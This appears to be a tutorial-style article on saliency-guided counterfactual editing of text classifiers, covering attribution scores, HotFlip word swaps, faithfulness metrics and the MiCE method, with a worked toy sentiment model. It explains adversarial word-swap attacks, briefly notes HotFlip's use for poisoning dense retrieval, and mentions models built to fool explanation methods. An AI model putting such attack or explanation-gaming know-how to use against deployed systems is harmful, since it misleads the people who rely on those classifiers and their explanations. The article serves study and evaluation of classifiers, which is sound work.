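# Saliency-guided counterfactual edits to text: explaining, attacking and hardening classifiers

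## What it means to edit salient words

A text classifier sorts texts into a fixed set of classes, such as positive and negative film reviews. Most current classifiers are neural networks, which compute each prediction from so many internal numbers that nobody can read the reasons for it directly. One way to investigate those reasons is saliency-guided editing, which finds the words that influence a prediction most, replaces a few of them and checks whether the prediction changes. Researchers use the edited texts to explain what a classifier responds to, to attack it, and to train classifiers that are harder to mislead.

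A classifier splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, computes a probability for each class, and predicts the class with the highest probability. *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (Madsen, Reddy and Chandar, 2021) illustrates this with invented outputs for real lines from film reviews. One line, "handsome but unfulfilling suspense drama", is negative, but the model in the illustration gives that class a probability of only 0.18. It therefore predicts positive, which is wrong because it differs from the true label, the class that a competent human reader would give the text.

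A model's decision boundary separates the inputs it assigns to different classes. With two classes, the boundary lies where both probabilities are 0.5. Nobody can draw the whole boundary of a network with millions of weights, but if changing one word in a text changes the predicted class, the boundary passes between the two versions.

A counterfactual edit is a small change to a text that makes the model predict another class. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) uses much the same definition when it prompts a language model to make a minimal edit to the words that are crucial for the classification. An adversarial example is an edited text that the model now gets wrong, although the edit did not change the true label. *Token-Modification Adversarial Attacks for Natural Language Processing* (2021), a survey of such attacks, includes this condition in its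 notation by giving the original and edited texts the same label.

### The loop

The methods in this field differ in almost every component, but nearly all of them go through the same five steps.

1. Score the tokens. Each token receives a saliency score, a number for how strongly it influences the prediction at hand (token importance and attribution are other names for it). White-box methods compute the scores from the model's weights and gradients, black-box methods from its outputs alone. Some methods take them from a second model, a proxy, on the assumption that the scores carry over.
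2. Choose the positions to edit, usually from the highest score downwards. How many to choose is a matter of judgement. As Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2024) point out in *A Survey on Natural Language Counterfactual Generation*, too many positions leave little of the original text, and too few may leave the prediction where it was.
3. Propose replacements. They can come from a dictionary of antonyms or near-synonyms, or from a masked language model, a model such as BERT whose training task is to fill in hidden words from their context. In recent work a large language model often rewrites the text.
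4. Query the classifier with each candidate and note the new probabilities.
5. Stop if the prediction has changed. Otherwise keep the most promising candidate and repeat. A budget puts an end to hopeless searches: *Towards Improving Adversarial Training of NLP Models* (2021) allows its search 200 queries when it produces training data and 2,000 when it evaluates a finished model.

The saliency scores only guide this search. They vary in faithfulness, meaning how well they reflect what the model relies on. An unfaithful score cannot produce a false flip, because step 4 tests every candidate on the classifier itself. But with unfaithful scores, the loop starts with the wrong words, uses more queries, and may change more of the text than necessary.

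Work on attacks describes the same procedure in other terms. *TextAttack* (2020), a software library for building attacks from interchangeable parts, treats an attack as a search with four components: a goal function that tests for success, constraints that determine which edits are allowed, a transformation that generates replacements, and a search method that queries the model and selects among the replacements. One of its search methods ranks words by importance and works down the ranking, which covers the first two steps above. The constraints, which have no step of their own in the list, filter the candidates between steps 3 and 4. They matter most to an attacker, who has to keep the meaning intact.

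Researchers still use this loop with large language models. In *iFlip*, Wang, Wang and Feldhus (2026) have a language model write a complete edited text, then test it on the classifier they want to explain. If the prediction has not reached the target class, they return the text to the language model with feedback, which can be a list of the most salient words, and start another round. They stop at the first success because further rounds can spoil a working edit.

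### A worked example

Take a sentiment model simple enough to check by hand. It gives every word a weight, adds the weights up to a sum s, and turns the sum into a probability:

P(positive) = 1 / (1 + e^(−s))

The review is "A dull film with superb costumes". The word "dull" has a weight of −2.0, "superb" has a weight of +1.5 and all the other words have a weight of 0. The weights sum to s = −0.5, so P(positive) is 0.38 and the model predicts negative, which a reader would agree with. The model's decision boundary is at s = 0.

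In an additive model, a word's weight can serve as its saliency score. "Dull" has the largest absolute weight, so the loop starts there. Suppose step 3 proposes replacing it with either "gripping", which has a weight of +1.8, or "tedious", which the model has barely learned and which has a weight of only −0.3.

| Text | Sum | P(positive) | Prediction | True label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A dull film with superb costumes | −0.5 | 0.38 | negative | negative |
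| A gripping film with superb costumes | 3.3 | 0.96 | positive | positive |
| A tedious film with superb costumes | 1.2 | 0.77 | positive | negative |

Whether an edit to a salient word is an explanation or an attack depends on the replacement. Replacing "dull" with either "gripping" or "tedious" changes the model's prediction from negative to positive. With "gripping", a reader agrees that the review is now positive, so the edit explains the original prediction: the model predicted negative rather than positive because of "dull", and would have predicted positive if that word had been praise. With "tedious", a reader still finds the review negative, so the model has made a new mistake and the edited text is an adversarial example.

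A flip also proves little by itself, because any replacement for "dull" that weighs more than −1.5 lifts the sum above zero, and that includes every neutral word in the vocabulary. "A French film with superb costumes" scores 0.82. It is perhaps a mildly positive review, but readers could reasonably disagree, and then the edit is neither a clean explanation nor a clean attack.

Failures like the one on "tedious" occur in both crude models and deep networks, so they can't be blamed on a model's crudeness or its depth. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), an early study of the problem in image recognition, notes that linear classifiers have it too, although many people regard it as a flaw of deep networks in particular.

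### The closest text across the boundary

Behind the loop stands an optimisation problem. Let f(x) be the class that the model predicts for the text x, and let d(x, z) be the distance between two texts. The counterfactual is the closest text with a different prediction:

x_cf = argmin over z of d(x, z), subject to f(z) ≠ f(x)

Bhan, Vittaut and colleagues (2023) state the problem in this form in *TIGTEC*, a method that masks and refills important tokens. With more than two classes, researchers often choose a target class y′ and require f(z) = y′ instead.

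Outside text, the problem is fairly easy to attack. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, had decisions about people in mind: an applicant who was refused a loan on an income of £30,000 learns that £45,000 would have been enough. To find such values they minimise

λ (f(z) − y′)² + d(x, z)

where f(z) now stands for the model's numerical score and y′ for the score they want. They raise λ step by step, which makes a missed target more and more expensive, until the score comes close enough. Ordinary gradient methods can do this because an income can change by a pound at a time. Words cannot. No English word lies a tenth of the way from "dull" to "gripping".

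Trying every possible edit is also impractical. With a vocabulary of 30,000 words, the six-word review above has about 180,000 variants with one word replaced and about 13.5 billion with two. Saliency scores make the search feasible by narrowing down the positions to try, but the loop is not guaranteed to find the closest text, only a reasonably close one.

Closeness also doesn't single out one answer. "Gripping" and "tedious" each replace a single word, so if d counts words, both solve the problem as stated. Wachter and colleagues raise a related difficulty, that it is at least as important for the counterfactual to come from a *possible* world as from a near one. Verma, Dickerson and Hines (2020), in *Counterfactual Explanations for Machine Learning*, illustrate the conflict between these two aims with two paths from one point across a decision boundary. The shorter path ends outside the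 region of the training data, while the longer one stays close to it. For text, the corresponding requirement is fluency, which is how natural the edited text is. Fluency rules out gibberish but not "a tedious film", which is good English.

The idea comes from both the social sciences and computer vision. Miller's *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) reviewed research on how people explain things to each other and concluded that they ask contrastive questions, about why P happened rather than some Q. *Explainable AI* (2017) adds Lipton's 1990 argument that such a question is often easier to answer than a plain "why", because only the difference between the two cases matters. In computer vision, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues searched for the smallest change r, measured by ‖r‖, that makes a network f assign an image x to a chosen class l, so that f(x + r) = l (*Intriguing properties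 of neural networks*, 2013). The changes they found were almost invisible, and they named the altered images adversarial examples. Wachter and colleagues called such a perturbation "a counterfactual by a different name". For text, they credit earlier work by Martens and Provost, who removed words from web pages until a classifier no longer labelled them "adult".

### Measuring an edit

The common measures have changed little in recent years. *Constraint-Aware Counterfactual Editing for Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (2026) and *Can Large Language Models Still Explain Themselves?* (2026) both still count flips, measure edit distance and compute perplexity.

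The flip rate is the share of texts for which a method finds an edit that changes the prediction; when the method is an attack, the usual name is success rate. For N texts x_i with edited versions z_i,

flip rate = (1/N) Σ 1[f(z_i) ≠ f(x_i)]

where 1[·] equals 1 if the condition in the brackets holds and 0 if not. When a study requires a particular target class, the condition becomes f(z_i) = y′_i, and many authors then speak of validity. The formula looks harmless, but a good deal depends on who plays the part of f. According to the survey by Wang and colleagues, some studies use a fine-tuned classifier, some a vote among several models, and some human annotators. The "tedious" edit counts as a success on the toy model and as a failure with human judges. *FitCF* (2025) has the same language model write the edits and classify them, and calls the result a soft label flip rate. In that arrangement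 a blind spot of the model can affect the edit and the verdict alike.

Minimality measures how little of the text changed. Ross, Marasović and Peters (2020), in *Explaining NLP Models via Minimal Contrastive Editing (MICE)*, take the word-level Levenshtein distance, which is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one text into the other, and divide it by the number of words in the original:

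minimality = Levenshtein(x, z) / |x|

Despite the name, lower is better. Both edits of the toy review score 1/6, or 0.17.

Semantic similarity compares meanings instead of words. An encoder e, itself a neural network, turns each text into a vector, and the measure is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors:

similarity = e(x) · e(z) / (‖e(x)‖ ‖e(z)‖)

Bhan and colleagues warn against measuring similarity with vectors from a sentiment classifier, because two reviews with the same sentiment would then look similar whatever their topics. A general-purpose encoder such as Sentence-BERT avoids this. In the *iFlip* experiments, Wang and colleagues use similarity as their measure of minimality, but a small edit doesn't always keep the meaning similar. Replacing "dull" with "gripping" changes only one word but reverses the verdict on the film. An attacker wants similarity as high as possible,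 whereas some loss is expected in an explanation because the edit is supposed to alter what the text says about the film.

For fluency there are two usual measures. Perplexity uses a language model that predicts each token t_i of the edited text from the tokens before it:

perplexity = exp( −(1/n) Σ log p(t_i | t_1, …, t_(i−1)) )

A perplexity of 40 means that the language model's predictions were on average as uncertain as a choice among 40 equally likely tokens, so lower values indicate more natural text. The language model is often GPT-2, even in papers from 2025 and 2026. Because some original texts are already odd, Bhan and colleagues report the ratio between the perplexities of the original and the edited text. Ross and colleagues also use a ratio, but compute it with a model that fills in gaps. They hide each token of a text in turn, average the model's loss (the penalty for poor predictions)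 over these versions, and divide the result for the edited text by the result for the original. The ideal value is 1.0, which means that the edited text is as predictable as the original.

When a method returns several edits for one text, researchers also report how diverse the edits are, often as the average distance between all pairs. A diverse set can show more than one way to change the classifier's prediction.

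No method can be expected to lead on every measure. Wang and colleagues observe in their survey that requiring smaller edits typically lowers the flip rate, and that methods that discard bad candidates before scoring have an unfair advantage over methods that score everything. A flip rate of 95% is a much weaker result if half of the edits were discarded first than if it covers every text in the test set. *Constraint-Aware Counterfactual Editing for Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* computes its quality measures on the candidates that pass its filter, but separately reports the yield over all generated candidates.

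## How tokens and swaps are scored

The editing loop starts with a saliency score for each token. Most scoring methods either use the model's gradients or remove words and record how the output changes.

A neural classifier first looks up a vector for each token, called its embedding, and computes everything else from these vectors. Let e_i be the embedding at position i in a text x of n tokens, and let p(c | x) be the probability the model gives class c. In the toy sentiment model, the embedding is a single number, the word's weight. The model predicts that "A dull film with superb costumes" is negative, with a probability of 0.62, and this predicted class is the one to explain.

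### Scores from gradients

The gradient of p(c | x) with respect to e_i is a vector that describes how fast the probability changes when the embedding at position i moves a little. A network computes the gradients for all positions together in one backward pass, a run through its layers in reverse order after the usual forward pass. The simplest saliency score is the length of this vector:

gradient norm: S_i = ‖∇_{e_i} p(c | x)‖

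A large value means the prediction is sensitive to changes at that position. As Madsen and colleagues note, the norm discards the sign, so it cannot separate words that support the class from words that oppose it.

In the toy model, the norm cannot distinguish between tokens. The probability depends only on the sum of the weights, so the derivative of P(negative) is −0.3775 × 0.6225 = −0.235 at every position, and "dull", "superb" and "with" all score 0.235. Exact ties are rare in a deep network, but the norm still measures how the output would respond to a change at a position and omits what the current word contributes.

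Multiplying by the embedding brings the word back in:

gradient times input: S_i = e_i · ∇_{e_i} p(c | x)

"Dull" now scores −2.0 × −0.235 = 0.47 and "superb" scores 1.5 × −0.235 = −0.35, while the other four words score 0. Each score is the word's weight in the model times a constant, and it is positive for words that support the negative prediction. Madsen and colleagues report the objection that the input is not part of the model, so multiplying the gradient by it may reflect the model less faithfully than the gradient alone.

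Both scores rely on the slope at a single point, and Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, show how that can fail. Their example is a network with one input, f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x). As x grows from 0 to 1, f rises from 0 to 1, and after that it stays flat. At x = 2 the slope is 0, so the input gets no credit, although nothing else could have moved the output. Their remedy, integrated gradients, averages the gradient along a straight line from an uninformative baseline x′ to the actual input:

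integrated gradients: S_i = (e_i − e′_i) · ∫₀¹ ∇_{e_i} p(c | x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

In the example, f has a slope of 1 on the first half of the line from 0 to 2 and a slope of 0 on the second half. The average slope is 0.5, and multiplying it by the distance of 2 gives 1, the whole change in f. The scores always add up to the difference between the model's outputs for the text and the baseline, a property called completeness. For the toy review, P(negative) is 0.50 at the baseline of zero embeddings and 0.62 for the full text. "Dull" scores 0.49 and "superb" scores −0.37, which add up to the difference of 0.12.

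In practice, a sum over points on the line replaces the integral. Sundararajan and colleagues suggest 20 to 300 points, each of which needs its own forward and backward pass. The user also chooses the baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues suggest zero vectors for text, while *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (Hase, Xie and Bansal, 2021) uses a row of mask tokens, the placeholders that stand for hidden words. All the gradient scores require white-box access.

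### Scores from removed words

Someone who can only query the model can delete a word and see what changes:

leave-one-out: S_i = p(c | x) − p(c | x without token i)

Scoring each word in an n-word text by deletion takes n + 1 forward passes. Deleting "dull" cuts P(negative) from 0.62 to 0.18, which gives a score of 0.44. Deleting "superb" raises it to 0.88, a score of −0.26. *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure* (2016), an early account of the method, applied it to words, phrases and units inside the network, and used erasures that improved the model's decision for error analysis. *Sequential Interpretability* (2020), a review, describes a variant that averages the relative change in log-likelihood over a whole corpus. A common alternative to deletion is to replace the word with a mask token, which keeps the text the same length.

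LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?*, fits a simple model to the complicated one in the neighbourhood of a single text. It samples k altered versions of the text, typically with some words missing, queries the model on each, and fits a logistic regression to the answers. Let p_j be the model's probability for version j and q_j the regression's. In the form that Madsen and colleagues describe, the regression weights w minimise

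LIME: −(1/k) Σ_j [ p_j log q_j + (1 − p_j) log(1 − q_j) ] + λ‖w‖₁

and w_i is the saliency score of word i. The last term pushes small weights to exactly zero, which leaves a short list of words. The toy model is itself a logistic regression, so with λ = 0 and a varied enough sample LIME recovers its weights, 2.0 for "dull" and −1.5 for "superb", with the signs reversed because the class is negative. For a real model it can take thousands of forward passes.

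SHAP borrows a rule from game theory for dividing a payout among players, the Shapley value. Put the words in some order, add them to an empty text one at a time, and note how much the probability changes when word i arrives. The score is the average of that change over all orders:

Shapley value: S_i = average over orders of [ v(B ∪ {i}) − v(B) ]

Here B is the set of words that come before i, and v(B) is the model's probability for class c when only those words are present. In the toy review only "dull" and "superb" have any effect, so only their relative order matters. Adding "dull" raises P(negative) from 0.50 to 0.88 if it comes first, and from 0.18 to 0.62 if it comes after "superb". The average increase is 0.41, and the same calculation for "superb" gives −0.29. The two averages also sum to 0.12.

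An exact calculation needs the model's output for every subset of the words, which means 64 queries for six words and more than a million for twenty. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017) shows that a weighted linear regression over the subsets yields the same values, and a sample of subsets then gives an estimate. This method, Kernel SHAP, gives a subset that keeps m of the n words the weight

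π(m) = (n − 1) / [ C(n, m) · m · (n − m) ]

where C(n, m) is the number of ways to choose m words from n. For six words the weight is 0.17 if one word remains or one is missing, and 0.03 if half of them remain. (The full and the empty text would have infinite weight, so the regression has to match the model exactly on both.) According to *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016), the regression estimates Shapley values much more accurately than averaging over a few sampled orders when the model is non-linear.

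### Attention weights, and a comparison

Many classifiers contain an attention layer, which condenses the vectors h_1, …, h_n that earlier layers have computed for the tokens into a single vector h:

attention: h = Σ a_i h_i, with a_i = exp(u_i) / Σ_j exp(u_j)

The layer computes a relevance value u_i for each token, and the weights a_i are positive and sum to 1. Using a_i as the saliency score requires no computation beyond the forward pass, but it does require access to the model's internals. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019) point out in *ERASER*, a benchmark for explanations that consist of excerpts from the input, that earlier layers entangle the inputs. The vector h_3 at the third position therefore also carries information from the rest of the text, so a high weight there does not necessarily mean that the third word matters.

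| Score | Model calls for n tokens | Access | "dull" | "superb" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm | 1 forward, 1 backward | gradients | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Gradient times input | 1 forward, 1 backward | gradients | 0.47 | −0.35 |
| Integrated gradients | 20 to 300 forward and backward | gradients | 0.49 | −0.37 |
| Leave-one-out | n + 1 forward | outputs | 0.44 | −0.26 |
| LIME | up to thousands forward | outputs | 2.0 | −1.5 |
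| Shapley value | 2^n forward if exact, fewer with sampling | outputs | 0.41 | −0.29 |
| Attention | 1 forward | internal weights | no attention layer | no attention layer |

The signed scores all put "dull" first and give "superb" the opposite sign. This agreement is almost inevitable in a model that only adds up weights, but it isn't guaranteed in a deep network. The methods do differ in how much compute they need. For a review of 300 tokens, leave-one-out needs 301 forward passes, while gradient times input needs one forward and one backward pass. The difference matters to an attacker who has to pay for every query.

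### From words to swaps

All of these scores concern the words already in the text. Choosing an edit also requires knowing what a particular replacement would do. *HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017) estimates this for every possible replacement at once, with little computation.

Let L be the model's loss on the text with its true label y, L = −log p(y | x). The loss grows as the model becomes less confident in the true label, so an attacker wants to raise it. Replacing word a at position i with word b moves the embedding there by e_b − e_a. A first-order Taylor expansion treats the loss as a straight slope from the starting point:

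L(x with b at position i) ≈ L(x) + (e_b − e_a) · ∇_{e_i} L

The estimated change in loss is therefore

ΔL ≈ (e_b − e_a) · ∇_{e_i} L

Ebrahimi and colleagues write this estimate with one-hot vectors, which are as long as the vocabulary and contain a 1 at the token's entry and 0 elsewhere. Replacing token a with token b subtracts 1 at entry a and adds 1 at entry b, so the estimate becomes ∂L/∂x_i^(b) − ∂L/∂x_i^(a), where x_i^(b) is entry b of the one-hot vector at position i. The embedding is a linear function of the one-hot vector, so by the chain rule ∂L/∂x_i^(b) = e_b · ∇_{e_i} L, and the estimate equals (e_b − e_a) · ∇_{e_i} L.

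HotFlip is faster because ∇_{e_i} L depends on the current text and not on b. One backward pass gives this gradient for all positions, and scoring each candidate then takes one dot product. Computing exact losses for the roughly 180,000 one-word variants of the toy review would take one forward pass for each, while HotFlip needs only one forward pass, one backward pass and a matrix multiplication in total.

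To make several edits in a row, Ebrahimi and colleagues recompute the gradient after each swap and use a beam search, which keeps the b most promising partial sequences at each step. Over r steps, this takes on the order of b·r forward and backward passes, while the exact version takes b·r·n·|V| queries, where |V| is the vocabulary size.

Setting e_b to the zero vector in HotFlip's formula gives −e_i · ∇_{e_i} L, which is gradient times input for the loss with the sign reversed. So, apart from the sign, gradient times input is HotFlip's estimate of how the loss changes when a word's embedding is replaced with the zero vector.

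In the toy model, the estimate is lower than the true change in loss. The derivative of the loss is P(positive) = 0.3775 at every position. Replacing "dull" with "tedious" moves the embedding from −2.0 to −0.3, so the estimated increase is 1.7 × 0.3775 = 0.64. The actual increase is 0.99, from 0.47 to 1.46. The estimate is too low because the formula uses only the slope at the start, 0.38, and the slope rises to 0.77 by the end. For "gripping", which is further from "dull", the estimate is 1.43 and the true change is 2.86.

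Both estimates are far too low, but they put the two words in the right order. In the toy model they always will, because the loss rises steadily with the sum of the weights. In a deep network the slope may change direction between one word and another, so the order may be wrong. Gil, Chai and colleagues (2019) note in *White-to-Black* that the estimate is not guaranteed to be correct, so they use the gradient only to discard weak candidates and run the model on a larger number of the rest. On sentences that a classifier had labelled toxic, this search needed 3.2 character changes on average to alter the label, against 4.5 for a standard beam search of width 10, but took almost three times as long.

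*Reproducing HotFlip for Corpus Poisoning Attacks in Dense Retrieval* (Li, Eustratiadis and Kanoulas, 2025) still divides the work this way. It ranks the whole vocabulary by e_b · ∇_{e_i} of its objective, then computes the exact objective for each of the top 100 words. It can drop e_a because e_a is the same for every candidate at a given position, but a search that compares swaps at different positions has to keep it.

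The formula does not account for meaning. It ranks "gripping" above "tedious" because "gripping" raises the loss more, and an attacker who follows that ranking will produce a review that really is positive. Ebrahimi and colleagues designed HotFlip for character-level models, where changing a letter rarely changes what a human reader understands. In their test, crowd workers' median accuracy fell only from 87.49% on the original news texts to 85.71% on the altered ones. For word swaps, they required a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 between the two embeddings and a matching part of speech, and they excluded function words and swaps between forms of the same word. Under these rules, one or two swaps produced adversarial examples for only 41 film-review sentences, 2% of those the model had classified correctly.

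### Where the scores break

Take the review "A dreary, lifeless film" and a model for which either adjective is enough. Let x₁ be 1 if "dreary" is present and 0 if not, let x₂ do the same for "lifeless", and let the model's score for negative be

f = min(1, x₁ + x₂)

With both words present, f is 1. Deleting either "dreary" or "lifeless" leaves it at 1, so leave-one-out gives both words a score of zero, the same score as "a" and "film". Their gradients are also zero, because f is flat around x₁ + x₂ = 2. Integrated gradients and Shapley values give each word 0.5, because both methods also evaluate f on texts, or points between texts, where one or both words are missing or only partly present.

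Redundancy of this kind is common in reviews, which tend to repeat their verdict. It also hurts the search, because a loop that works down a leave-one-out ranking reaches the two decisive words late. When it edits one of them, the output does not change, so the loop has no basis for keeping the edit. Testing pairs of words would solve the problem, but a text of 200 words has 19,900 pairs.

If a prediction needs both words, deletion gives them too much credit in total. Suppose the score is f = min(x₁, x₂), where each input is 1 if its word is present and 0 if it is removed. Removing either word lowers the score from 1 to 0, so each gets a credit of 1, although removing both also lowers the score by only 1. Methods whose credits add up to the total change can still divide it differently. Sundararajan and colleagues apply two such methods to the same function with inputs of 1 and 3. Integrated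 gradients assign the whole change to the first input, while Shapley values give each input half. They call a preference between the two results somewhat subjective.

Another problem is that text with missing words is unlike anything in the training data. Hase and colleagues object that people expect a saliency score to reflect what the model learned from data, but on unfamiliar input the output depends partly on things nobody meant to measure, such as the model's random initial weights. Researchers have often made a different argument, that one cannot tell whether the output changed because information is missing or because the text is strange. Hase and colleagues find this argument too weak because, for a given trained model, replacing the words is unambiguously what changed the prediction.

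To illustrate this with the toy model, suppose that its vocabulary contains a mask token that never occurs in training, so the token's weight stays at its random initial value, say −0.5. Masking "film" lowers the sum of weights from −0.5 to −1.0 and raises P(negative) to 0.73. "Film" thus gets a score of −0.11, although the word's weight is zero. If the mask token's initial weight were +0.5, the score would be +0.12. Hase and colleagues make the same point with a BERT model that classifies single words, where every word's score depends on the prediction for a lone mask token, an input the model was not trained on.

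They also compared how much five ways of removing words disturb a model. They removed random tokens from sentence pairs and film-review sentences, then measured the accuracy of BERT and RoBERTa (a close relative of BERT). Two methods reduced accuracy least: replacing the tokens with mask tokens, and stopping the model from attending to the removed positions. Deleting the tokens reduced accuracy by up to 4.72 points more than the better of these two, and replacing them with zero vectors by up to 10.45 points more. Filling the gaps with words generated by a language model and averaging the predictions was regularly more than 10 points worse, even though this method produces the most natural text. The generated words may add evidence for another class, and accuracy is only a rough measure of how unfamiliar the text is.

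Their solution is to add incomplete texts to the classifier's training data. For each training text, they add a copy with the same label but only 5% to 50% of the tokens. This raised accuracy by up to 22.9 points on such incomplete texts and lowered it by 0.7 points on ordinary ones. The method helps a developer who is about to train a classifier, but not someone who has to explain or attack an existing one, because retraining would produce a different model.

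LIME and SHAP query the model on altered texts, and the unfamiliarity of these texts also makes deceit possible. Madsen and colleagues cite work showing that a dishonest developer can build a model that behaves badly on real inputs but well on altered ones, so that the explanations look harmless.

Finally, a score for removing a word does not determine what to put in its place, and it can even direct the search to the wrong position. "Film" has a weight of 0 in the toy model, so deleting it changes nothing and every removal score ranks it below "dull". Yet if "masterpiece" has a weight of +2.5, "A dull masterpiece with superb costumes" reaches a sum of 2.0 and a P(positive) of 0.88. A loop that edits only the words with the highest removal scores would not try this swap until it reached "film". HotFlip would find it immediately, with an estimated change in loss of 0.94, because it scores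 each replacement together with the word it replaces.

### Testing whether a score is faithful

DeYoung and colleagues define two measures of faithfulness that later researchers have widely adopted. Let r be the set of words that a saliency method ranks highest, and x∖r the text without them:

comprehensiveness = p(c | x) − p(c | x∖r)

sufficiency = p(c | x) − p(c | r)

Comprehensiveness should be high, because removing the words that the model relies on ought to lower its confidence. Sufficiency should be low, despite its name, because those words alone ought to keep the confidence nearly as high as the full text does. For the toy review and r = {"dull"}, comprehensiveness is 0.62 − 0.18 = 0.44 and sufficiency is 0.62 − 0.88 = −0.26. The negative value means that the model's confidence is higher on "dull" alone than on the whole review.

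Both measures depend on how many words r contains. To avoid relying on one cut-off, DeYoung and colleagues remove the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of tokens in turn and average the results:

(1 / (|B| + 1)) Σ_{k=0}^{|B|} [ p(c | x) − p(c | x∖r_k) ]

Here |B| = 5 is the number of cut-offs, r_k is the set of words up to cut-off k, and r_0 is empty. They applied the measure in 2019 to classifiers that combined BERT with a recurrent network. On film reviews, LIME reached a comprehensiveness of 0.187, simple gradients 0.142, attention 0.129 and a random order 0.058. On FEVER, a dataset of claims to check against source texts, LIME reached 0.212, while attention scored 0.037, hardly more than a random order at 0.034. However, attention agreed best with the words that human annotators had marked in the film reviews. It can therefore produce explanations that people find plausible but that reveal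 little about the model. Madsen and colleagues add that studies of attention have reached contradictory conclusions, partly because they measured different things.

LIME's lead needs some caution because LIME estimates the effect of removing words, which is also what comprehensiveness measures, so the test favours methods like it. Comprehensiveness also shares these methods' weaknesses. In "A dreary, lifeless film", a method that correctly names "dreary" as a word the model relies on gets a comprehensiveness of 0, because "lifeless" still supports the same prediction.

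Texts with missing words are unfamiliar to most classifiers, and this affects the tests as well. Hase and colleagues compared ordinary BERT classifiers with ones trained on incomplete texts. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about Wikipedia passages, they drew random sets of words and kept the best one. The comprehensiveness of these sets was about 56 points for the ordinary models and 32 for the retrained ones, so a good part of the higher figure came from how easily unfamiliar text disrupts an ordinary model. When they limited every method to the same number of passes through the model, typically 1,000, this random search beat LIME, the best of the saliency methods, on sufficiency in nine comparisons out of ten.

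More recent theory suggests that no score is likely to be right for every purpose. In their survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) argue that every such method rests on assumptions, such as what it means for a word to be absent and which baseline to compare the text with. They cite a study of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. They also cite a proof that no method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements at once. They conclude that when two methods disagree, there is usually no way to say which is correct until someone decides which requirements matter. They recommend reporting the assumptions together with the ranking.

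This conclusion is mathematical, so it applies to large language models too, but it does not establish how faithful any one score is on them. Nearly all of the 105 works in the survey's corpus date from 2024 or earlier, and the measurements by DeYoung and colleagues and by Hase and colleagues were made on models of BERT's generation. Users who reach a language model through an interface that returns only text also have no gradients or attention weights. Without class probabilities, leave-one-out can only show whether the answer changed, and most single deletions would not change it.

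## Explaining a classifier by masking and refilling its salient words

A saliency ranking shows where to edit a text but not what to write there. Three methods from 2020 to 2023, MiCE, TIGTEC and CLOSS, choose the new text in different ways. All three aim to explain the classifier, so their edits may change the text's true label. MiCE trains a text generator to rewrite salient passages to fit a given class. TIGTEC replaces one token at a time with suggestions from a masked language model. CLOSS moves the text's embeddings towards the other class and then looks for words that match. The experiments tested BERT and closely related classifiers, and the scores below describe models of that period.

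### MiCE

MiCE, the method of Ross and colleagues, uses two networks. One is the classifier under study, which stays fixed. The other is an editor based on T5, a language model whose pretraining task is to fill gaps of one or more words. An unmodified T5 fills a gap with whatever suits the surrounding text, whichever class that supports. Ross and colleagues therefore train it to take a label into account:

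1. Take a text from the classifier's training data and compute the gradient of the classifier's score for the label with respect to each embedding. The sum of the absolute values in each gradient is the token's saliency score.
2. Hide the highest-scoring tokens, between 20% and 55% of the text. Neighbouring hidden tokens form a single gap.
3. Write the label in front of the text and train T5 to restore the hidden words.

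Suppose the label is "negative" and the text reads "A ___ film with superb costumes". The context suggests praise, and only the label points to "dull". Because the hidden words are those most closely tied to the class, the label helps with most gaps. Over many examples, the editor learns to rely on it. The labels can come from the dataset or from the classifier's own predictions, which are useful when there is no labelled data.

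To explain a prediction, MiCE writes a different label in front of the text. Ross and colleagues choose the class to which the classifier gives the second-highest probability. A round of editing then goes as follows:

1. Rank the tokens by gradient, hide the top share of them and write the target label in front.
2. Sample 15 fillings from the editor and run the classifier on each.
3. Adjust the hidden share by bisection between 0% and 55%. The first attempt hides 27.5% of the tokens. If a filling reaches the target class, the next attempt hides 13.75%, and otherwise 41.25%. Each round tries four shares.
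4. If nothing has reached the target class, keep the three edited texts with the highest target probability and start another round from them. Give up after three rounds.

Bisection assumes that if masking and refilling a certain share of the text does not change the classifier's prediction, masking and refilling less will not change it either. With randomly sampled fillings this is likely but not certain, so the search can miss a smaller edit.

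In one of Ross and colleagues' examples, a reading-comprehension question asks how Ann and her children will travel to Linda's home. Linda writes in the passage that she will meet them at the train station, and the classifier answers "by train". With "on foot" as the target, MiCE replaces "the train station" with "your home on foot", and the classifier's answer changes to "on foot". The edit explains why the classifier chose "by train" rather than "on foot". Explaining why it chose "by train" rather than "by car" would need a different edit, and a plain list of salient words cannot show that difference.

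The experiments used RoBERTa classifiers on three datasets: film reviews from IMDB, newsgroup posts on six topics, and multiple-choice reading questions from RACE. Lower minimality scores are better, and the ideal fluency score is 1.0.

| Dataset | Classifier accuracy | Flip rate | Minimality | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 95.9% | 100% | 0.173 | 0.981 |
| Newsgroups | 85.3% | 99.2% | 0.261 | 0.968 |
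| RACE | 84% | 91.5% | 0.331 | 0.981 |

These figures are for an editor trained on the classifier's own predictions. With the dataset's labels, the flip rate on RACE rises to 94.5%.

The flip rate alone says little about the quality of the method. An editor without any of the special training still flipped 99.5% of the IMDB reviews, because a search that tries so many fillings will almost always find one that works. The training mainly makes the edits smaller: without it, minimality was 0.360, about twice as high. The labels account for most of this gain, provided that the editor sees them both in training and when it edits. With labels in training only, minimality was 0.327, and with labels at editing time only, it was 0.362. (Hiding random words instead of salient ones also made the edits larger.)

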